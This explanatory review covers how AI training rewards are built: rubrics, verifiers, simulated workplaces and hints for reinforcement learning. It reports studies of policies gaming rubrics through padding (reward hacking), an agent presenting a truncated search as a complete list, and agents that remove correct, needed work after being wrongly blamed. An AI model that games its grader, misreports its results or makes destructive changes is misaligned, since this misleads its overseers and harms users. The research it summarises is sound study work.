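The researchers found the errors because Astra was so reliable that its disagreements were worth checking. With a weaker model, they would probably have dismissed the same disagreements as the model's mistakes. Rechecking only disagreements also can't catch a wrong answer that the model and the specialist share. Two other problems left a convention unclear, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

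### Proofs that need no human marker

In mathematics, a computer can do all the marking when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check each step against the rules of logic. The program needs no answer key, and a confident tone does not affect it. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the problems AI agents have solved. OpenAI released its solution with a formal proof in September 2026.

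People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Most mathematics is also written in ordinary language rather than a formal one. *LeanPRM* uses Lean's results on individual steps to train a verifier for such proofs. This removes the need for people to mark individual steps, but the verifier is again a learned model that can make mistakes.

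Even in physics, much of the work has no verifiable answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with such an answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. In their experience, AI agents are still poor at judging which problems are interesting.

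## Professionals who write tasks and rubrics, 2023 to 2026

Developers hire professionals to write tasks that come with an answer key, a set of tests or a rubric. Developers can reuse these to grade any number of attempts, whereas a person's grade applies to only one.

### Verifiers for mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming suited this approach first, because an ordinary program can mark the answers. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trace it to Tülu 3, an open project for training language models, and credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular in 2025.

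In mathematics, a person provides a problem and its answer. Programming tasks take more work, because the tests have to check that a change does what it should without breaking existing features. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,700 coding tasks built by experts. Each task lists requirements that a program can check one by one, so an attempt can earn partial credit. But if a test that passed before the change now fails, the reward is 0. Without this rule, a policy that met eight of ten requirements and broke an existing feature could still earn 0.8.

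After one pass through these tasks, the model solved more problems on the first try in all six outside benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Four of the six were released after the experts had finished.

Programs can check far less in ordinary writing. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark for following instructions, uses 25 kinds of rule, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can write nonsense and still pass, as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

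### How a rubric becomes a reward

For work with no single right answer, a model grader reads the attempt and decides whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward, the weighted share of criteria met:

R(x, y) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

- x is the task and y is the attempt.
- K is the number of criteria.
- w_k is the weight of criterion k.
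- s_k is 1 if the attempt meets criterion k and 0 if it does not.

A tax question shows how this works. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a data vendor, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date keeps a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, because she will have lived there for two of the previous five years. But if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, she could lose it. A rubric for this question might look like this, with invented criteria and weights:

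| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that both dates qualify | 3 | Met | Met |
| Warns about the August 2027 deadline | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Gives the $250,000 limit | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Explains the two-in-five-years rule | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Lists the records Anna should keep | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 6/10 = 0.6 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

If these are the only two attempts, their average score is 0.65, so B has an advantage of +0.05 and becomes more likely. With equal weights, A would earn 0.8 and B 0.4, and training would favour A, which leaves out the deadline.

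Some developers add other kinds of criteria. One version from Mehta and colleagues includes bonus criteria, which can only raise the reward, and penalty criteria, which can only lower it. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train models to use software tools safely. They divide their criteria into four groups, including safe choice of tools and helpfulness, and give a group a penalty score if the attempt breaks any of that group's strict rules.

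### Making one task

The best-documented tasks come from benchmarks, although the same steps produce training tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI had professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, from nursing to property sales. The writers had an average of 14 years' experience, and fewer than one applicant in ten got the work. ComplexConstraints, by Mehta and colleagues, contains 1,075 writing and planning tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. Between them, the two projects show the whole process:

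1. An expert chooses a realistic piece of work. GDPval's writers drew on their own jobs and matched each task to an official US list of what people in that occupation do.
2. The expert writes the request and gathers the files that go with it. About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks need at least one file, and one task has 38.
3. The expert writes a reference answer. By the experts' own estimates, this kind of work takes an average of 404 minutes for the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI published.
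4. The expert writes the criteria, using the reference answer as a guide. GDPval skips this step, because its graders compare each output with the expert's.
5. The expert tries the task on current models and adjusts it if they always pass or always fail.
6. Other experts review it. Each GDPval task had at least three reviews and an average of five. One reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could do the task with the files provided.

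An expert who knows the subject can still write bad criteria. Mehta and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help improving their Spanish and, in the same request, fluently summarises an economics article in Spanish. A criterion based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which this user does not need. Their writers therefore read several models' answers and put the user's purpose into their own words before writing any criteria.

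Splitting a rubric into very small criteria can also reward wrong answers. If one criterion is for naming the right drug and another is for giving the right dose, an answer with the right drug and a dangerous dose gets half marks. Mehta and colleagues advise writers to make each criterion the smallest unit that still means something by itself.

The writer also has to check that the model grader applies each criterion correctly. In ComplexConstraints, the writer marked an answer by hand and compared the result with the grader's, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

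### What reuse saves

Suppose a rubric costs $300 and training uses it to mark 320 attempts, for example 16 attempts on each of 20 passes through the tasks. Human labor then costs 94 cents per attempt. An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends ten minutes marking each attempt costs $16.67 per attempt, or about $5,300 for all 320.

The saving depends on how often developers reuse the rubric. At these prices, a rubric breaks even with marking by hand at 18 attempts on a task. If a policy made only one pass through the tasks, with 16 attempts at each, marking by hand would be slightly cheaper.

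However, professional work often takes much longer than ten minutes to mark. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time, which costs $86 at typical wages. At that rate, marking 320 attempts would take 581 hours and cost about $27,500. A rubric for such work would also cost more than $300, since the reference answer alone takes $361 worth of an expert's time.

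The model grader adds very little to the cost. In a small training run for *Autorubric* (2026), grading roughly 12,800 attempts at short tasks cost about $12, or about a tenth of a cent each.

### Simulated workplaces

Language models that work as agents, using software to carry out tasks over many steps, need somewhere to practise without affecting real customers. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a fictional online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties and company policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so mistakes do not carry over to other attempts. A model grader then checks the agent's final response, for example to see whether it identified that a power supply was too weak for a graphics card.

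The shop also reproduces some annoyances of office software. Its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't show whether there are more. In a task that required listing all November orders of a product, GPT-5.2 received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A rubric writer with access to the database can count the orders and make the full list a criterion.

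People who build a workplace around a task may make the task too easy. *WorkWorlds* (2026) built a company first and then tested agents on eight tasks, either in that company or with materials experts had selected for each task. The pass rate rose from 68.0 per cent in the company to 76.7 per cent with the selected materials, because the agents found the evidence more often. Replacing one expert's selection with another's changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points.

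A language model can also simulate the workplace by making up a plausible result for each action. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), practice in this kind of simulation raised scores on office tasks involving three applications from 27.3 to 34.5 per cent and worked better than practice with the real software. A model also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so this approach reduces the need for people to build the workplace or write its marking scheme.

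### What training on expert rubrics achieves

Researchers first used large collections of expert criteria to test models. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. That is about ten criteria per conversation. Also in 2025, Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* used a separate rubric for each question to train models in medical and scientific reasoning.

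The two projects by Mehta and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence from 2026 on training with experts' rubrics. In one, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks. In the other, they trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, on a single pass through 1,000 tasks in the simulated shop, with 16 attempts at each.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
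| Writing and planning tasks | New tasks of the same kind, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| | AdvancedIF, following complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Simulated shop | New tasks in the shop, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| | τ²-Bench, customer service in retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

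On new tasks of the same kind, the small model nearly matched an untrained model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9 per cent of the criteria. The outside tests matter more because other people wrote them, so a model could not pass them by learning one team's habits. The small model practised only on single requests, but after training it kept to earlier instructions in 45.7 per cent of long conversations, up from 23.6 per cent. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that earlier training on office work, without any programming, raised a model's score on a coding benchmark from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

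These trials show that training on expert tasks works, but they don't show how much the experts' rubrics contributed, because neither trial compared those rubrics with others for the same tasks. The small model's results come from a single training run. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written tasks.

Loye and colleagues compared rubrics written by a language model, GPT-5.1, with a simpler reward based on a few fixed rules about refusing requests and choosing safe tools. They averaged four measures of unsafe behaviour, so a lower score is better. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent with the rubrics and to 24.2 per cent with the fixed rules. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the two rewards gave almost the same result (24.8 and 26.4 per cent).

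### Rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric for every task takes so much expert time that many developers have a model do it. The best direct comparison is *RubricBench* (2026). Mehta and colleagues report that a model grader in this study was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Adding more model-written rubrics brought diminishing gains, while adding more human-written ones kept helping.

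Model-written rubrics often lack the specific facts that make a criterion useful. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested a system that writes rubrics for finance questions. On three benchmarks, the system reproduced 40.7 to 80.8 per cent of the experts' criteria, including the expected values. The other systems tested identified most of the experts' criteria but left out the values. If a criterion requires a company's profit margin but doesn't give the figure, the grader may accept a wrong one.

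Expert graders nevertheless found all the model-written rubrics in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) acceptable or mainly acceptable. But it is easier to approve listed criteria than to notice a missing one.

Experts can also contribute without writing rubrics. Lv and colleagues trained a rubric-writing model on experts' choices between research reports. The model received a reward of +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it did not, with smaller adjustments for format and quality. The experts' choices therefore influence the rubrics it writes for questions that no expert has seen. Research systems trained with these rubrics improved more than those trained with rubrics from general language models.

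No study described here has trained the same model on the same tasks with both human-written and model-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues compare their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with another team's 6.7-point gain using model-written rubrics, but the two teams used different models and training methods.

### Agreement on single criteria

Graders often disagree about which of two long answers is better, but they can agree closely when they judge an answer against specific criteria. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people check 12 research reports against a total of 3,695 criteria. Two people with doctoral-level training independently judged whether a report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and their kappa was 0.841. Specific criteria can also help model graders. In *RubricsTree* (2026), kappa between automated scoring and medical experts was 0.787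 with yes-or-no criteria, compared with 0.431 for a system that applied general principles.

Agreement is much lower when a criterion calls for professional judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so two physicians would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). This makes kappa a little under 0.4.

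Differences between physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks, so replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important context or had ambiguous wording, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer tasks might therefore reduce some disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3 per cent of its variation.

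The criteria in DRBench Pro required much less judgement. A language model had written them from Wikipedia, and each was met if a report covered a particular fact, such as a link between two people or events. The checkers did not decide whether that fact belonged in a good report. Two tax advisers could likewise agree on every "met" and "not met" in Anna's case and still disagree about which answer is better, if one gives the deadline four times the weight of the $250,000 limit and the other weights them equally.

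Huang and colleagues' results show how much the weights matter. Experts gave 72 reports an overall score from 1 to 10. When the researchers counted the criteria each report met, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.597. It rose to 0.833 when they combined the same judgements using a formula that rewards broad coverage and connected facts.

People also differ when they write the criteria themselves. The annotators in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* wrote an average of 10.7 criteria per question, and any two of them differed by an average of 3.6. Two annotators' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7 per cent of the time. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of prescribing for kidney disease, notes that its second rater applied labels the lead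 researcher had written, so their agreement showed that another person could apply the rubric, but not that the rubric was right.

A high agreement rate on criteria can be largely due to chance. For *Exposía* (2026), two instructors marked students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Their average agreement was 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.198 after a correction for chance. On several criteria, more than nine marks in ten were the same, which inflates the uncorrected figure.

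### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

Disagreement between experts about which criteria matter becomes a bigger problem in training, because the policy learns to satisfy whatever is on the list. If every criterion rewards the presence of something, adding text can raise the reward but never lower it. A policy answering Anna could earn full marks by reciting every rule about selling property, but she might not notice the deadline.

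*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this pattern in medical training. The policy's score for covering the required points rose five points, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer was appropriate fell 28 points, to less than half its starting value. After training, the policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. When two model graders compared answers without seeing any rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer about two-thirds of the time and the other nearly always did.

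Better grading does not solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong model graders that applied the rubric accurately. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, but without it, graders of the same standard preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The rubric rewarded the listed points but left out qualities such as relevance and brevity.

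These results raise questions about trials that report only rubric scores. Mehta and colleagues read a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no general decline in quality. This is weaker evidence than a blind comparison, but their model also improved on outside tests, which counts against the idea that it only learned to get high scores from its grader.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them, but it cannot add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria during training as the policy's mistakes change. It changed 45.2 per cent of the HealthBench criteria used in its experiments, for instance by spelling out the evidence an answer needs.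 People can also write penalties for faults they expect, such as padding.

### Writing tasks that models still fail

A task is useful for training only if the policy sometimes fails it, and such tasks have become harder to write as models improve. GDPval's tasks take professionals an average of seven hours, yet graders in 2025 rated 47.6 per cent of the best model's outputs as good as or better than the expert's. Some of the apparent failures were also doubtful, since when other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured its work.

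Task writers can make a task harder by giving less guidance. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to an average of 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data, and GPT-5 did worse. Surge AI uses the same idea in its 50 simulated tax assignments, which contain 1,789 files in total. In one, the client believes their company operates only in Alabama, but a work log shows crews in five states. In Anna's case, OpenAI's Astra failed to find the deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus found it every time.

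In October 2026, the best model passed 10.8 per cent of these tax assignments, partly because an attempt must meet at least 95 per cent of the criteria to pass. ComplexConstraints requires an attempt to meet every criterion, and a typical task has 19. A model that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass such a task 38 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁹). The best score on ComplexConstraints in June 2026 was 40.4 per cent. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even if it does most of the work correctly. Tasks that models rarely pass are still useful for training, because the reward depends on the share of criteria met.

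Models can also adjust task difficulty themselves. In Zhang, Ding and colleagues' *ARISE-RL* (2026), one model writes tasks and rubrics and another attempts each task eight times. The first model gets the largest difficulty bonus, of 2, when four attempts succeed. The bonus falls to 1 for two or six successes and to 0 if all the attempts succeed or all fail. The first model must also use a real tool, such as a flight search, before writing criteria that depend on the tool's results.

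Over three rounds, the tasks became harder and a solver with 9 billion parameters raised its average score on four benchmarks from 47.7 to 56.9 per cent. Without the difficulty bonus, its success rate at planning trips was 53.7 per cent instead of 59.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on small models, for which many tasks are difficult. They still needed people to review the questions and rubrics in their own two benchmarks, which they used to measure whether the solver had improved.

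## Hints for language models that fail every attempt, 2018 to 2026

A language model can't learn from a task if it fails every attempt, however good the task's rubric or answer key is. A hint can help the model succeed for the first time.

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with each other. The policy makes a group of attempts, often eight, and each one receives this advantage:

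A = (r − m) / s

As before, the advantage starts as the attempt's reward, r, minus the group's average reward, m. GRPO then divides this difference by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. Programs add a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.

If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, each reward r equals the mean m, so all the advantages are 0.

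A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the size of the group, the chance of such a mixed group is:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate, p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A hint that raises the success rate from 1 to 30 per cent makes groups of attempts with both successes and failures about twelve times as common. A hint that practically gives away the answer is no use, because a group in which every attempt succeeds has no differences to learn from, just like a group in which every attempt fails.

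A policy is stuck on a task when p × G is far below 1. Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they have to decide how many failures are enough to treat a task as stuck. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) count a problem as hard if the model fails all of 128 attempts. They let each attempt run to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), because a shorter limit cuts off some attempts that would have succeeded. Even 128 failures do not prove that the model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all 128 attempts 28 per cent of the time.

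### Starting near the end of a game

Game-playing agents had the same difficulty earlier. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, because it has to get past several ladders, a rope and a skull to reach the first key. Salimans and Chen (2018) solved this in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* with one recording of human play. The players were novices, so they used a tool to rewind the game and undo mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in a recording that lasted about 15 minutes.

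The agent did not copy the recording. It practised from points along it:

1. The agent started just before the end of the recording, where it had little left to do.
2. It practised from there by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. When at least 20 per cent of its attempts matched or beat the person's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point back a little.
4. This continued until the agent started at the beginning of the game.

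Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake ends the attempt. An agent that guesses needs on the order of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, to succeed once. If it works backwards from the goal, it has only one new choice to learn at a time and needs on the order of 20² steps, or 400, in total.

The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the person had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. But it coped badly with small disturbances. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated its previous action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on the games Gravitar and Pitfall. It needs software that can restart a task from any point.

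### Giving a model the opening of a solution

Text is easy to restart, because developers can put the opening of a solution into the prompt. Qu and colleagues use this in a method called Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE):

1. They collect mathematics problems that the model fails 128 times, each with a solution by a person or another reliable source.
2. They try openings of different lengths and keep the shortest one that leads the model to at least one correct answer. If none does, they pick an opening at random that is less than a quarter of the solution.
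3. They add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
4. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening, and a program checks the final answers.

The update changes only the probability of the model's own continuation, so the model does not learn to reproduce the person's text. Unlike the game agent, the model does not have to work through a series of earlier starting points.

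The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 256 hard problems, in some cases mixed with 1,000 easier ones. They then tested it without hints on the same hard problems and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest for school students:

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Copying the full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
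| Hard problems, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and easy problems, no hints | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and easy problems, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The model improved a lot on the hard problems even without hints. Some of them were evidently not impossible for it, since the untrained model solved 7.4 per cent when given 16 new attempts, and training can reinforce even a single success. Hints mainly increased the number of problems that the model could solve at least once.

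Hints made the largest difference when the training set also contained easy problems, as most real training sets do. Without hints, the easy problems almost stopped the model from learning the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, since the updates favour problems the model already earns rewards on. They also tried to solve the hard problems by encouraging more random word choices, or by rewarding the model when any of several attempts succeeded. Neither did better than ordinary training.

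The model had trained on the hard problems, so it could have remembered part of a solution it had seen as a hint. The contest results are better evidence that it learned something more general.

Copying the reference solutions made the model worse at the contest than it had been before training. People's written solutions look very different from the long reasoning such models use to reach an answer, so a solution can be useful as a hint even if it is a poor example to copy. Somebody still has to write the solution, and *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, points out that POPE applies only to problems with known solutions, which are expensive in some fields.

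### Hints that models write

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the learner writes its own hints. If all its attempts at a problem fail, it reads a reference solution and writes a short plan for solving the problem, without carrying it out. It then tries again with the plan in the prompt. If it still fails, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level. People supply only the problems and the correct answers. The learner still depends on a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, for the reference solutions.

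Hints work better if they change as the learner improves. In one test on extremely hard problems, Liao and colleagues prepared ten hints per problem before training and used a different one each time. New hints that the learner wrote during training raised average accuracy by a further 2 percentage points.

In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write the hints. It reads the problem, the reference solution and one of the learner's failed attempts, so it can address the learner's current mistake. It writes four hints, and the learner makes eight attempts with each. The hint-writer gets a higher reward for hints that are likely to produce a mix of correct and incorrect attempts, and a lower reward when the correct attempts depend heavily on the hint. The human contribution is the same as before, since the team used the same 15,000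 problems.

Both methods need an answer that a program can check, which a mathematical proof doesn't have. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to produce better demonstrations instead. One model writes a solution while a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares it with a solution written by a person. If the first model stops making progress, the system deletes everything after the last useful paragraph, inserts a hint in that model's style and lets it continue. The hints have five levels, from naming the next goal to working out the difficult step, and become stronger after a failure and weaker after progress. A smaller model then learns to copy the finished solutions.

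The writer model often ignored the hints. It started the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returned to its own approach, or it stopped reasoning immediately. So the researchers blocked such words for the first 200 tokens after each hint. Of 2,500 problems, the writer solved 768 alone and 1,362 with hints. On the rest, it ignored or contradicted even the strongest hints.

### How much the hints add

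All results in this table come from tests without hints. Results for the first two methods are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. AIME is an American school contest. Graders marked the proofs on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Method | Model trained | Test | Training without hints | Training with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written hints (Liao and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | Six-test average | 21.9% | 23.9% |
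| | Qwen2.5-7B | Six-test average | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | Six-test average | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Trained hint-writer (Xia and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | Six-test average | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Six-test average | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Hints inserted into demonstrations (Mahdavi and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024–2026 | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| | | Proofs, mean score | 0.97 | 1.15 |

The gains are modest and require extra computing. For Qwen2.5-7B, training took 2.3 times as long with self-written hints and about 2.6 times as long with the trained hint-writer. For the weaker Llama model, which failed more often and so needed more hints, the hint-writer made each step take 3.8 times as long. The researchers compared training runs with equal numbers of steps, so spending the extra time on more attempts instead might have produced part of the gain. A faster version of self-written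 hints, which chooses the hint level from the learner's earlier success rate, took 1.2 times as long and reached 41.9 per cent.

Even with self-written hints, the Llama model never found a correct answer to 30.0 per cent of its training problems, down from 40.2 per cent without hints. For Qwen3-4B, the share without hints was only 1.3 per cent.

The inserted-hints method uses no reinforcement learning, so it has a different baseline, a model trained to copy the writer's unedited solutions, including the failures. A second model, trained to copy only the 768 correct unaided solutions, scored 59.9 per cent on AIME and 1.04 on proofs. Inserted hints clearly did better than this second model on AIME, but the difference in mean proof score could be due to chance.

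### Learning to solve the problem without the hint

A model given a hint in the prompt may learn to use the hint without getting better at the original problem. The lawyer's hint about "change of control" carried the same risk.

Qu and colleagues changed one instruction so that the model had to continue from the partial solution without repeating or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. Their explanation is that a model normally goes back over the earlier steps while it works, so it also learns to succeed from positions closer to the start. Without the hint, it only has to reach one of these positions. A model that never goes back learns to succeed only from the point where the hint stops.

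Liao and colleagues tried removing the hint from the update so that the model would have to learn the unaided task. The model made its attempts with the hint, but the update treated them as attempts at the plain problem. Average accuracy was 56.5 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent when the hint stayed in, so the mismatch between the two prompts did harm. As a safeguard, the researchers' own method gives hints only after the model has failed without them. The model needed fewer hints as training went on, which suggests that it was learning to solve the problems alone.

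Xia and colleagues measure the dependence directly. For a correct attempt y at problem x with hint h, they define its reliance on the hint as:

ρ = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

If the attempt is equally likely with and without the hint, ρ is 0. They prove that the success rate without the hint, p, and the rate with it, p_h, satisfy:

p ≥ p_h · e^−ρ

Here ρ is the average over correct attempts. If a hint raises success to 30 per cent and the average reliance is 2, the policy must already succeed at least 4 per cent of the time without the hint. A hint that raises success from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent must have an average reliance of at least log 300, or 5.7. When a policy is stuck, every useful hint therefore involves some reliance, and the hint-writer can only try to keep it close to this minimum.

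The formula describes the policy before the update, so it does not guarantee that training will help. In practice, the researchers also divide ρ by the length of the attempt, so the exact bound no longer applies. Their comparison with a hint-writer that had no penalty for reliance is better evidence. Without the penalty, reliance rose steadily during training, and the final averages were 23.7 per cent for Llama and 42.7 per cent for Qwen, compared with 24.6 and 44.2 per cent with the penalty.

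The penalty also changed the style of the hints. One problem asks for the path of the point where two moving lines cross. The hint-writer with the penalty used 18 words to suggest describing the point with a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13 per cent of attempts succeeded. The hint-writer without it used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations, and 38 per cent succeeded. But the penalty doesn't reliably prevent hints from giving too much away. For a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, the published hint mentions a result "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25.

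Inserted hints avoid this problem in another way, because they are part of the text the student learns to write and never appear in its prompt. After training, the student wrote similar passages itself in 30.5 per cent of its proof attempts. Mahdavi and colleagues could not show that these passages caused the higher scores. Too many hints did harm. When the researchers removed 219 solutions in which even the strongest hints had brought no progress, the student finished 927 of 1,440 proofs without getting stuck in a loop or running out of space, up from 820.

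### People who help while an agent works

Almost nothing has been published about people writing hints during a large training run. In the experiments above, people or another model wrote the reference solutions before training began, and no person watched the model fail and then advised it. AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so some may use such hints without reporting it.

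The time needed to write hints by hand suggests why researchers use models instead. Without hints, the Llama model never solved about 6,000 of its 15,000 problems. At ten minutes each, a person would need 1,000 hours to write one hint for each of those problems, and the hints would become less suitable as the model changed.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that people help while it is in use. It decides whether a new customer of the payment service TikTok Pay is the same person as someone on a watchlist. After a first judgement, the agent answers a set of questions about its own reasoning and rates its confidence. If its confidence is not high, it can ask a compliance expert for the answer, an explanation or a rule. It stores the reply with the date and marks older rules that conflict with it. The underlying language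 model does not change, so this is not reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested the agent on 11,846 real cases in the order in which they had arrived. Only 156 were true matches.

| Questions allowed | True matches found | Other customers correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None (the language model alone) | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| No limit (3,121 asked) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

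Explanations helped more than answers alone. An agent that could ask only for the correct decision found 79.5 per cent of the matches with 100 questions. Choosing when to ask mattered less. A simpler agent that asked whenever its confidence was low found 87.2 per cent with 1,000 questions.

Even so, the agent was far from ready to decide alone. With 1,000 questions it would find about 139 true matches but wrongly flag about 2,300 other customers. A match usually stops a person from opening an account. He and colleagues also tested the agent on legal contracts, but a language model played the expert in those tests, so they provide little evidence about help from people.

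### Guidance that is wrong

If a reliable verifier marks the answer in training, a wrong hint does limited damage because the attempts fail and only computing time is wasted. An agent at work lacks this protection, so ARIA could store an expert's mistake and apply it to later cases. He and colleagues list wrong or inconsistent advice among the system's limitations.

An agent can also do harm by accepting criticism too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but a later message or file blamed it for a fault. The agent could find the reasons for the work in its files, but not the facts that would settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

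The 14 models tested in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, damaged correct work in between 12.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, but removed it anyway. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and made the damaging change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already found evidence supporting the original work.

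Simple safeguards reduced the average rate of damage for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four kinds of agent software. The rate fell from 41.9 per cent to 13.2 per cent when the instructions required new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work. It fell to 10.8 per cent when a program monitored the agent for signs of giving in and then blocked any irreversible action until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the action.

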